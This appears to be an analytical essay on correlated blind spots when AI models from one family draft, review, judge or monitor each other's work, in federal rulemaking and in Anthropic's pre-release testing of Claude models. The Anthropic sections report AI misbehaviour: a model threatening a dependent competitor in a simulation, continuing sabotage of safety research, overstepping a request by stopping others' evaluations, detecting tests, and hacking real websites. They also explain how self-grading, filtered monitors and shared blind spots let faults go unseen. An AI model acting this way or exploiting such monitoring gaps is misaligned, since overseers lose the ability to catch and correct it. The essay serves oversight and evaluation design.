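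The nearest known case is SweetREX, a tool for cutting regulations. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in summer 2025. Documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* show that SweetREX would recommend which rules to keep or delete and review more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours. Its developer said it ran mainly on Gemini, according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government Regulation*.

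If HUD had used the whole tool on one rule, Gemini would probably have both recommended the deletion and summarised the objections to it. Lawyers would have reviewed the recommendations and HUD staff would have made the final decision, but under the instructions, deletion was the default and anyone who disagreed was asked to write down why. HUD's public list of AI uses does not include SweetREX, and the documents don't show whether the tool influenced any rule, according to a source familiar with them who spoke to FedScoop.

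Federal rulemaking is therefore exposed to correlated errors, but nobody has documented a rule that went wrong because of them.

### Following one omission

Suppose DOT proposes to let long-distance bus companies take bookings for wheelchair spaces only through a mobile app. A model drafts the preamble, which counts the companies' savings and the time passengers will save but leaves out wheelchair users who live where there is no mobile signal. The department receives 20,000 comments, and forty of them, from rural passengers and clinics, explain that these people will no longer be able to book a bus to hospital.

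A model from the same family sorts the comments. It files the 40 comments about rural passengers under "technical problems with the app", alongside 900 complaints about crashes and forgotten passwords, and summarises them all as doubts about the app's reliability. Staff then ask the model to draft a response to the summary, and it writes that companies must repair faults within a day. This is a sensible answer to the 900 complaints, but like the proposal, it leaves out the rural passengers.

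This would be a shared blind spot, which can arise without favouritism. A sentiment tool wouldn't help, because it could correctly mark all 40 comments as opposed to the rule and still leave out their argument, which the agency must answer however many people made it.

The error is far from certain. A model that overlooked these passengers when drafting may well notice them when a comment names them and describes their problem, because that is easier than thinking of a missing group unprompted. An agency would have to measure how often a model misses objections to its own draft.

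Several people could still catch the mistake, depending on what they see. A lawyer who receives only the summary and the response will have trouble noticing it because the two match, and an OIRA reviewer who reads the finished preamble has the same difficulty. The original comments are normally public, so a challenger could show them to a court, but somebody has to be willing to sue, and the rule may already be in force by then.

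The best chance is probably for an employee to read some original comments before seeing the summary. That person also needs the draft's list of affected groups, because comments are most useful for revealing what the list leaves out. A random sample of 200 comments would have only a 33% chance of including at least one of the 40, and a 95% chance would require about 1,450 comments. Sampling each heading separately works much better here, because 60 comments drawn from the 940 under "technical problems with the app" would have a 93% chance of including at least one.

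### Ascher's safeguards

Ascher compares a language model to a capable junior employee whose work a manager has to check. He would therefore have an agency produce only as much AI text as its staff can properly review. He also thinks agencies shouldn't use AI where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. Sorting comments may fail this test, because it is hard to confirm that a summary is complete without reading the comments.

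In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that verifying AI-assembled evidence and looking for gaps in it would probably take longer than having experts assemble it themselves. She gives no measurements, but if she is right, the 20-minute draft saves little time unless somebody skips the checking.

Ascher suggests two ways to test comment summaries without repeating all the work. An agency could have a model summarise the comments from a past rulemaking and compare the result with the agency's own analysis. For a new rule, it could check the summary against a sample of comments that staff have independently judged significant. Both tests are sound because they compare the model with judgments it did not make. However, agencies publish their responses to comments, so the model may have been trained on those from past rules. It would be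 safer to use rules that agencies finished after the model's training ended. Staff may also have missed comments the first time, so cases in which a court faulted an agency for ignoring a comment would be especially useful.

Ascher's advice on repeated prompting is weaker. He recommends asking a model the same question more than once because its answer can differ each time. He is right that differing answers reveal uncertainty, but his claim that matching answers should increase confidence holds only for errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

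Suppose an agency asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group of comments raises a harm that the draft leaves out. On 90 of the questions, the model has a 10% chance of error each time it answers, independently of its earlier answers. On the other ten, it is wrong every time.

| Times asked | Questions on which all answers agree | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
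| 1 | 100 | 81% |
| 2 | 84 | 87% |
| 5 | 63 | 84% |
| 20 | 21 | 52% |

Asking twice helps because it exposes many of the random slips. After that, requiring complete agreement makes the unanimous answers less accurate, because each further attempt can produce a random slip that breaks the agreement on one of the other 90 questions, while the ten consistent errors always remain. By the twentieth attempt, those ten errors make up almost half of the unanimous answers. Taking the majority answer avoids this decline, but it can never be right on more than 90 of the 100 questions.

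The numbers are invented, and the balance between random and consistent errors will differ from task to task. Consistent errors may well be common, since rewording the questions hardly helped Kohli's panel of nine judges. The missing bus passengers would be a consistent error if the model left them out of every version of the summary. Ascher requires human review of everything a model produces, so his scheme doesn't depend on repetition. But an official with 20,000 comments and a deadline might treat five matching summaries as a substitute for that review.

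He also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind each output, in case somebody steered the model towards the answer they wanted. DOT's policy would delete prompts and outputs automatically after seven days unless staff had saved them as official records. Agencies often accept comments for 30 or 60 days, so the prompts behind a proposal could be deleted before anyone reads the comments on it.

### Rules that don't name their author

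Outsiders can rarely tell whether AI helped write a rule. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes the problem in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, whose abstract Legal Theory Blog published in September 2026. Opponents have to know which rule AI drafted before they can challenge its use, but AI text can pass undetected and agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules. Courts also generally presume that officials have done their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Dooling points out that the public never knew which staff members or contractors wrote a rule, but says this was easier to accept when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing.

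Dooling's objection goes beyond disclosure. In *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025), she argues that officials with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write their reasons, because writing is part of thinking. On this view, it is not enough to have a person check the AI's draft, or to have a model from another family review it, even if that model caught every factual error.

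A federal agency can follow the reporting guidance for public AI inventories without disclosing that a model wrote a particular preamble or summarised the objections to it. Agencies listed 3,611 uses in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, but the White House's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets them report widely used applications collectively. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025*, for example, counts writing assistance and document summarisation among the routine uses that don't need separate entries.

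In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment in which his organisation asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI on a proposed rule. The comment also asked about the product, the prompts, the outputs and how staff had checked them. Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to such a request, although the law may not require it to disclose every use. The reply would reveal a shared model family only if it named the underlying model at each stage, not just the product.

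In October 2025, the legal group Student Defense sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025) says the department had not responded to a request for records, including records of who supplied any such system.

### What overworked staff miss

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that people miss comments too. ProPublica reported that DOT has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. DOGE assumed in a presentation to HUD that staff take about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments, which is 1.3 seconds per comment if it means one person's time. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumption was badly wrong and that reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. Still, tired people reading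 that many comments will overlook some, and a model that processes every one might well overlook fewer. The model should be compared with staff working to real deadlines, and Ascher's test on past rules could provide that comparison.

Human errors can also be correlated. If the same officials write a proposal and answer the comments, they may dismiss an objection for the same reason they failed to think of it. An agency that already works this way might benefit from using a model with a different perspective for either job.

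That is a good argument for using AI, but a poor one for using the same model family to write the proposal and sort the comments. Two tired officials will probably not miss all the same comments, and officials at another agency will have other blind spots. If many agencies rely on one model family, it could overlook the same small group's comments on many rules at once. Staff shortages make these errors harder to catch because fewer people are left to read the original comments.

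## An AI company testing its own models before release

When an AI company decides whether to release a model, it relies heavily on tests it runs itself, and AI models now do much of the testing. In this case, the new model's behaviour is the draft, and the models that question it and score its answers are the reviewers. If the reviewers come from the same family as the new model, they may favour it or fail to recognise its faults.

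Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this work in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These reports make the company easy to study, but they don't show that it relies on its own models more than its rivals rely on theirs.

People make the final decision. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, specialist teams reported on the model's dangerous capabilities and another internal team criticised their report, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what level of safeguards the release needed after considering results that Claude models had helped to produce.

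### Where Claude tests Claude

The table lists the main jobs that Claude models did, according to the Opus 4.6 system card and two later ones. The later cards are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released to the public.

| Model under test | Claude model that did the work | Work |
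|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Debugged the test software and analysed results |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Summarised and rated several hundred thousand training transcripts |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Questioned the model and scored its behaviour in 2,300 sessions |
| Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6 | Screened 1,000 test transcripts for deliberate underperformance |
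| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Summarised and rated several hundred thousand training transcripts |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Questioned the model and scored its behaviour in 2,600 sessions |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment |

Anthropic calls these sessions of questioning a behavioural audit. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario, usually written by a person. It then sets the new model's instructions, plays the user and often makes up the results of any tools the new model tries to use. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it on several dozen measures, such as deception and recklessness. Claude therefore writes much of the test as well as running and marking it. If the investigator never sets up a situation in which a model from its own family would behave badly, that behaviour won't appear in the conversations,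 and even a perfect judge will miss it.

People see only part of this material. In the check for deliberate underperformance, a researcher read the 20 transcripts or excerpts that Sonnet 4.6 scored above a threshold and found one possible case. This review corrects the grader's false alarms but not its misses, because the card describes no human reading of the other 980 or so. Reading a random sample of those would have given some idea of how much the grader missed.

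### Mythos as its own judge

Anthropic had always used an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of models grading their own output favourably. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors at drawing out bad behaviour, so the company ran the audit twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself.

Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos favoured itself. On no measure did Mythos score significantly worse than an older model under one evaluator and significantly better under the other. But a bias can be large without reversing a result, as in this invented example, where lower scores are better:

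| Judge | Score for Opus 4.6 | Score for Mythos | Mythos's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Mythos | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Both judges score Mythos higher, but its lead is 0.4 points larger under one judge than under the other. That difference is the total extra credit the two judges give their own behaviour. Outsiders can't calculate it because the published scores average the two judges.

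Even that calculation could be misleading, because each model both investigated and judged. If Mythos were especially good at exposing its own weaknesses but lenient in scoring them, the two effects might cancel out. Anthropic could separate them by having each model also score the conversations the other conducted.

The new model did not grade itself in the Opus 4.8 audit. Anthropic again reports that the two evaluators generally agreed and that switching between them would not have reversed any significant result.

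These audits mostly compare Claude models with one another. If a judge is equally lenient towards all of them, the audit can still show that a new model behaves better than the last one. But a release decision also depends on how often the model does something dangerous, and a lenient judge will underestimate that rate. A fault that the judge fails to recognise in any Claude model will seem absent from all of them.

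To compare its models with other companies', Anthropic used Petri, an open-source tool that runs a similar audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as investigators, and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave scores that were then averaged. An early version of Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the safety measures. Averaging dilutes any bias that only the Claude judge has, so this test gives better evidence than the internal audit did that Mythos's good scores don't come from favouritism. However, the test was much smaller, with 362 investigations per model and six main measures.

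Publishing each judge's scores separately would make Petri even more useful. Judges from three developers scored the same conversations, so outsiders could then measure how much each judge favors models from its own family, as Awuni and colleagues did.

### Telling the judge that Claude wrote it

Anthropic also tested directly whether its models favour work they believe is Claude's. Each judge read transcripts of an AI agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved. Some transcripts included an unacceptable action, such as misleading the user. The instructions attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model.

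Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave noticeably higher scores when told that the work was Claude's, especially if its instructions identified it as Claude. Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of four versions of the test. The shift was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It was under 0.1 points for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and not significantly different from zero.

This is a clean test of the label, because the transcript stays the same while the stated author changes. It helps to think of a score as the sum of three parts:

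score = safety as the judge perceives it + familiarity bonus + label bonus

Comparing the same transcript under two labels measures only the label bonus. The familiarity bonus, which a judge might give to text that resembles its own, cancels out because the text is identical. A small Claude model wrote every transcript, whatever the label said. Anthropic chose a model that was not among the judges so that the test would not measure whether judges recognise their own work. In the experiment with medical answers, hiding authors' names barely reduced favouritism, so a small label bonus is weak evidence that the familiarity bonus is small too.

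Comparing a judge's scores under two labels also fails to reveal blind spots that the judge shares with the agent. Suppose an agent gives itself extra permissions and the judge doesn't flag it. If the judge gives 9 out of 10 under both labels, it is rated perfectly impartial even though it missed the violation both times.

The same transcripts could help measure this blindness. Anthropic could count how many unacceptable actions each Claude judge let through, then give the transcripts to judges from other developers, along with transcripts from another company's model for comparison.

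### A model that repaired its own tests

The Opus 4.6 card discloses that staff, under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the software behind its tests, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, roughly one with harmful goals of its own, could use such work to influence the measurement of its abilities. The company did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it thinks its training is unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of them in this model.

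The second reason is weaker if any of that evidence came from tests the model helped to repair. The company's account also focuses on deliberate interference, although an unintentional mistake could do similar damage. A model that misunderstands a task could build the same mistake into the program that marks the task, as with the benefits office's £300 test.

Anthropic warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is working to reduce the risk. The errors it has corrected in the card so far are small. For example, it lowered one web-search score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Nothing suggests that Claude's debugging caused this error.

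According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected to the debugging and was also concerned that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation.

### Claude reviews the report

By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic was also asking Claude to check what the company wrote about Claude. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos found the draft broadly accurate but noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training. Anthropic published the review and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

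The chat channels made this a better check than rereading the draft alone, because they recorded what staff knew and worried about. Mythos could therefore detect a known problem that the draft left out. It was much less likely to detect a problem that everyone at the company had missed, since that problem would not appear in the draft or the discussions.

Anthropic also had to tell Mythos to avoid earlier reviews of this kind. Without that instruction, the model found Claude's review of the previous card and wrote a very similar one. An organisation that gives its reviewer access to old reviews may get the same conclusions again and mistake them for new support.

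Simple errors still get published. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the relevant section gave it as "very low".

### Evidence that does not depend on Claude

Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview generally agreed about Opus 4.8, but evaluators from one model family may agree only because they share assumptions. This possibility makes their agreement less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe or even that the evaluators missed anything.

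Anthropic's training methods may strengthen the objection. Opus 4.8 learned partly from text that other models generated. The card doesn't name those models, but if they were Claude models, the judges might favour Opus 4.8 the way teacher models favoured their students. However, the company says its alignment tests don't use the same prompts or detailed scenarios as its training.

Outside testers have found problems that Anthropic's own tests did not reveal. Andon Labs had an early version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business in competition with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than the other two, and at one point it made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to stop supplying them. Anthropic found this test valuable because it does little testing of long, competitive interactions, though it expects the final version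 would have behaved somewhat better. The scenario probably mattered more than the choice of judge. A Gemini judge reading the conversations from Anthropic's audit might not have found the problem either, because few of them resembled this simulation.

Another outside group tested whether early versions of Mythos would undermine safety research, and saw no unprompted attempts. But when the testers gave it a transcript in which such an attempt had already begun, the later of two versions continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. They also found that Mythos could often tell when it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Changing the judge would not solve that problem, because every judge would see only how Mythos behaved in the tests.

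Interpretability tools can help here because they examine a model's internal activity, which no judge can read in a transcript. They suggested that Mythos privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so it is hard to say whether 29% is unusual.

The most serious problems with Mythos Preview emerged during internal use. Before allowing wide internal use, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. Staff then encountered a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations too. Anthropic attributes the failure to catch these problems in testing to the short testing period, the rarity of the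 worst behaviour and the difficulty of simulating long working sessions. None of these has much to do with the evaluators' model family, so evaluators from different families might well have missed the problems too.

Experts also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand for each of the two later cards. Anthropic reports "many hundreds of hours" of expert time for Mythos Preview and "over a hundred hours" for Opus 4.8.

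Some outside organisations review the company's reports without repeating its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of the company's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Such a reviewer can spot a weak argument but will have trouble discovering what the underlying tests missed.

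METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February conclusion about its models' research abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. The survey makes the company less dependent on automated scores, but the 16 colleagues may share assumptions of their own.

### The August 2026 risk report

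On July 24, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and cited the "very low" alignment risk of the more capable Fable 5. Three weeks later, the company's new risk report raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

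Anthropic's routine checks missed at least one serious problem. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

The report also describes how Claude monitors Claude after a model enters internal use. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 screen much of the activity, further automated steps filter their alerts, and researchers read about 50 of those that remain each week. Anthropic found that the filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards many genuine problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them.

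This is much closer to a miss rate than the label test is, and thezvi explains why the pattern of misses matters as well as the number. Suppose the filter discards 60% of genuine alerts at random. If a model misbehaves ten times, the chance the filter discards all ten alerts is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the filter instead always discards alerts about one kind of misbehaviour, researchers will never see that kind, however often it happens. A blind spot the monitor shares with the model would have the same effect.

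Claude Opus 4.8 now reviews changes to Anthropic's code, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of these reviews. Claude also reviewed the company's risk report and raised a concern about how far the alignment tests can be trusted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but did not, and thezvi recommends that it do so next time.

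## How an organisation can detect shared blind spots

Few organisations can have experts spend hundreds of hours reading transcripts, as Anthropic did. The benefits office can still measure how often its reviewer approves the drafter's mistakes, but it needs cases where it knows the right answer from a source other than the two models.

### Planting known mistakes

Seeded-error testing is the quickest way to get such cases. Someone puts a known mistake into a draft and checks whether the reviewer catches it. The office could do this in four steps:

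1. List the mistakes the drafter has really made, using appeals, complaints and staff corrections.
2. Take drafts that caseworkers have confirmed as correct and put one of these mistakes into each. Where the drafter's original wrong drafts survive, use those instead.
3. Mix them with untouched correct drafts and send them all through the normal review process, once to the current reviewer and once to a reviewer from another family.
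4. Have a person check whether each objection identifies the planted mistake, then compare the two miss rates.

Suppose the current reviewer misses 40% of the drafter's mistakes and the other reviewer would miss 20%. To detect that difference, each reviewer needs to see roughly this many errors:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80 errors per reviewer. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one would take about 290. The formula assumes that the reviewers see different errors. Giving both reviewers the same 80 errors usually makes the test more sensitive, because neither can then get an easier set by luck.

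One review run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs. Song used fresh sessions of one model to review the same material three times. It contained 150 planted errors, and the three runs found 56, 37 and 29 of them.

The other reviewer may also do better because it is more capable. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. To separate the effect of ability from that of being related to the drafter, the office would need a crossed design, in which both reviewers also check an unrelated drafter's mistakes. If the related reviewer missed 30% of those and the other missed 20%, only ten of the original 20 points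 would be specific to the related pair. To confirm a ten-point excess, each reviewer would have to check about 600 errors from each drafter, which is too many for most offices, but an office can choose the better reviewer without knowing why it is better.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. Zubeldia and colleagues used four types of error at three levels of severity, from a slightly misquoted figure to a reversed conclusion. They spread each paper's errors over three copies, so that no copy had unrealistically many, and kept a fourth copy clean to count false alarms. Clean copies are essential because a reviewer that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

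In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after a first set proved too easy. Some of the errors were omissions, such as deleting the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. The office's test should therefore include drafts that leave something out, such as an allowance for a disabled child, as well as drafts that get something wrong. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments.

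The test should also match the reviewer's normal workload. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of planted errors when it read one document at a time and 2.8% when it read a large batch. With the large batch it also reported errors that none of the documents contained, so a count of its findings would not have shown how many real errors it caught.

Seeded errors probably make a reviewer look better than it is. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that errors written by a model may contain unnatural wording that gives them away. The drafter's own wrong drafts avoid this problem because their reasoning supports the mistake. The office also shouldn't ask a model from the drafter's family to invent the errors, since it can deliberately plant only mistakes it recognises. A list of errors based on appeals will contain too few overpayments, because people seldom appeal against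 receiving too much money.

### Experts judging a random sample

To find mistakes that nobody thought to plant, the office needs a reference sample, a set of real cases that independent experts have judged. It draws approved cases at random and gives the experts each claim and the policy, but not the draft, the reviewer's verdict or either model's reasoning, which might sway them. Ideally two experts decide each case separately and a third settles any disagreement. The office then compares their decisions with the drafts. The experts also judge the drafts that the reviewer rejected.

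In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer approves 910 of the 1,000 drafts and rejects 90. Suppose the experts judge 300 of the approved drafts and find 18 wrong, which suggests that about 55 of the 910 are wrong. They also judge all 90 rejected drafts and find 45 wrong.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter right | 855 (approved) | 45 (rejected) |
| Drafter wrong | 45 (rejected) | 55 (approved) |

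The reviewer's 55% miss rate in the table is a rough estimate. With only 18 errors in the sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 65%.

Experts can't discover a blind spot that keeps cases from being flagged if they read only flagged cases. If the office tried to save time by having experts read only the 90 drafts that the reviewer flagged, they would learn that half the rejections were justified, but they would see none of the 55 shared mistakes. If a policy change then made both models get another 30 claims wrong in the same way, the reviewer would approve those 30 drafts as it had approved the correct ones before, and the flagged pile would not change.

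The table also helps the office decide what kind of reviewer to look for. Error rates alone account for ten of the 55 shared mistakes and correlation for the other 45, so the office should try a reviewer that errs on different claims. Correlation can account for a smaller share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on statements already known to be true or false, using simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted the same false statement about 9% of the time, and independent errors would have produced roughly half of this overlap.

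With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors, where both models were wrong, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors were slightly more common across families. The joint error rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The models judged fixed statements rather than one another's drafts, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when models review drafts. Because the rate varies so much between pairs, an office still has good reason to measure it for the models it uses.

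Reference samples work least well when errors are rare. If experts find no mistakes in 300 approved drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Even large studies have this problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so an office with a panel of reviewers should count the cases on which they all fail rather than estimate the number from pairs.

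If the experts misread an ambiguous rule in the same way as the models, the table will show the shared mistake as a correct decision.

### A second opinion from another family

Expert time is expensive, and a model from another family can help an organisation choose which cases experts should review. The organisation takes a random sample of approved cases, has the outside model decide each one, and sends the cases where the two decisions differ to an expert.

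Suppose an office has an outside model review 300 approved drafts, 18 of which are wrong. The model disputes ten of the wrong drafts and 14 of the correct ones. Staff read these 24 drafts and find ten mistakes, whereas 24 drafts chosen at random would contain one or two. The other eight mistakes are among the 276 drafts on which all the models agree. If the office stopped there, it would report an error rate of 3.3% instead of 6%. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the agreed drafts.

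There is reasonable evidence that disagreement between models is a sign of error. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, one small open model answered questions and another estimated how improbable each answer was. The researchers scored this estimate by the chance that it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a broad test of knowledge, the estimate scored 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

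Many organisations can't see the probabilities that this method needs, but they can compare the two models' answers. On school maths problems, comparing answers scored 0.90 and surprise scored 0.62, although comparing takes more computation because the second model has to work out every answer. The signal failed when the models had similar gaps in their knowledge. For one pair on trivia questions, surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

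The outside model should judge whether a claim is true before it sees the draft. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model had written to each of 674 olympiad maths problems. Choosing the answer that most of a panel reached independently gave a correct result 72.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% when a single model scored the candidates. Some of that gain must come from using several models rather than from having them work independently.

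Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which 53 graduate students put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check, Ding found that two Claude models gave the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance. The four models on Liu's main panel, all from different developers, gave the same wrong answer to 3% of 198 science questions.

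The office can also check for shared errors without experts by asking two reviewers, in separate sessions, whether a household's income is within the limit and whether it is above the limit. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements in this way. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could show that at least 2% to 11% were false.

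The consistency check can't detect an error when two reviewers both wrongly say that an income of £300 is above the limit and not within it, because their answers are as consistent as those of reviewers who applied the rule correctly. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without knowing the right answers or making further assumptions, nobody can rule out that two models are wrong about everything they agree on. Better models also contradict themselves less, so passing the check is only weak evidence that their answers are right.

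### Estimating errors from the overlap

With two reviewers, an organisation may be tempted to estimate how many errors both have missed. Ecologists count fish by a method called capture–recapture, in which they mark one catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is:

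N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the second reviewer finds 80% of the errors the first one found, it probably finds 80% of all errors, provided it is just as likely to find the errors the first one missed. When the reviewers share a blind spot, this condition fails because both tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and neither reviewer can see 50 of them. Each reviewer finds 40 of the other 50, and 32 of these are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together the reviewers have found 48 errors, so the estimate suggests that two remain, when 52 actually do. The reviewers find the visible errors independently (each finds 80%, and 80% of 80% of 50 is 32), so the shared blind spot can't be detected from these counts.

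Song's counts show the same failure with real reviews. Of 150 planted errors, a fresh session of the drafting model found 56 and a model from another developer found 64, with 35 found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates about 102 errors in all. The two reviewers had found 85 between them, so the estimate implies that about 17 remained, but they had missed 65. The estimate was too low even though one reviewer came from another model family.

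Capture-recapture models estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between inspectors' findings. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four human inspectors, none of these models was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of defects. Adding inspectors helps, but four AI reviewers from one model family could still share a blind spot.

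A list of errors drawn from a different kind of evidence helps more. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. When he used only two activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 test runs (he excluded another 23 because of problems with their records). When he added a record of what the agent had changed, the interval contained the true count in 269. For the benefits office, the equivalent might be a list of overpayments found through tax records, without any model reading the draft.

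An estimate based on three sources can still be wrong if the sources are not independent. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the third record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. He concludes that an organisation has to examine how its sources work to establish whether they are independent, because it cannot tell this from the estimate.

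If the estimate suggests that many errors remain, the office still has good reason to keep looking, provided staff have correctly matched the errors that both reviewers described. A small estimate, however, does not justify ending the search.

### When the model changes

A miss rate applies only to the models and instructions that the office tested. Parikh (2026) notes in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* that providers update models without notice. He ran the same short tests on dozens of models, usually for a few cents each, so the cost of running a model should not stop the office from repeating its test. The benefits office's main expense would be staff time to prepare the errors and check the results.

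One reasonable routine is to plant 25 new errors every month. If the reviewer normally misses 20%, it will miss about five. The office could investigate whenever the reviewer misses nine or more, which would happen by chance about one month in 20. If the miss rate rose to 40%, the office would have about a 73% chance of detecting the change in the first month. The office should run the full test of 80 errors before switching either model, and after any major change to its instructions or policy. It should also draw a new reference sample at least once a year, because the monthly errors cover only known kinds of mistake. Parikh also warns that published test questions can end up in training data, so the office should keep its errors private and replace them regularly.

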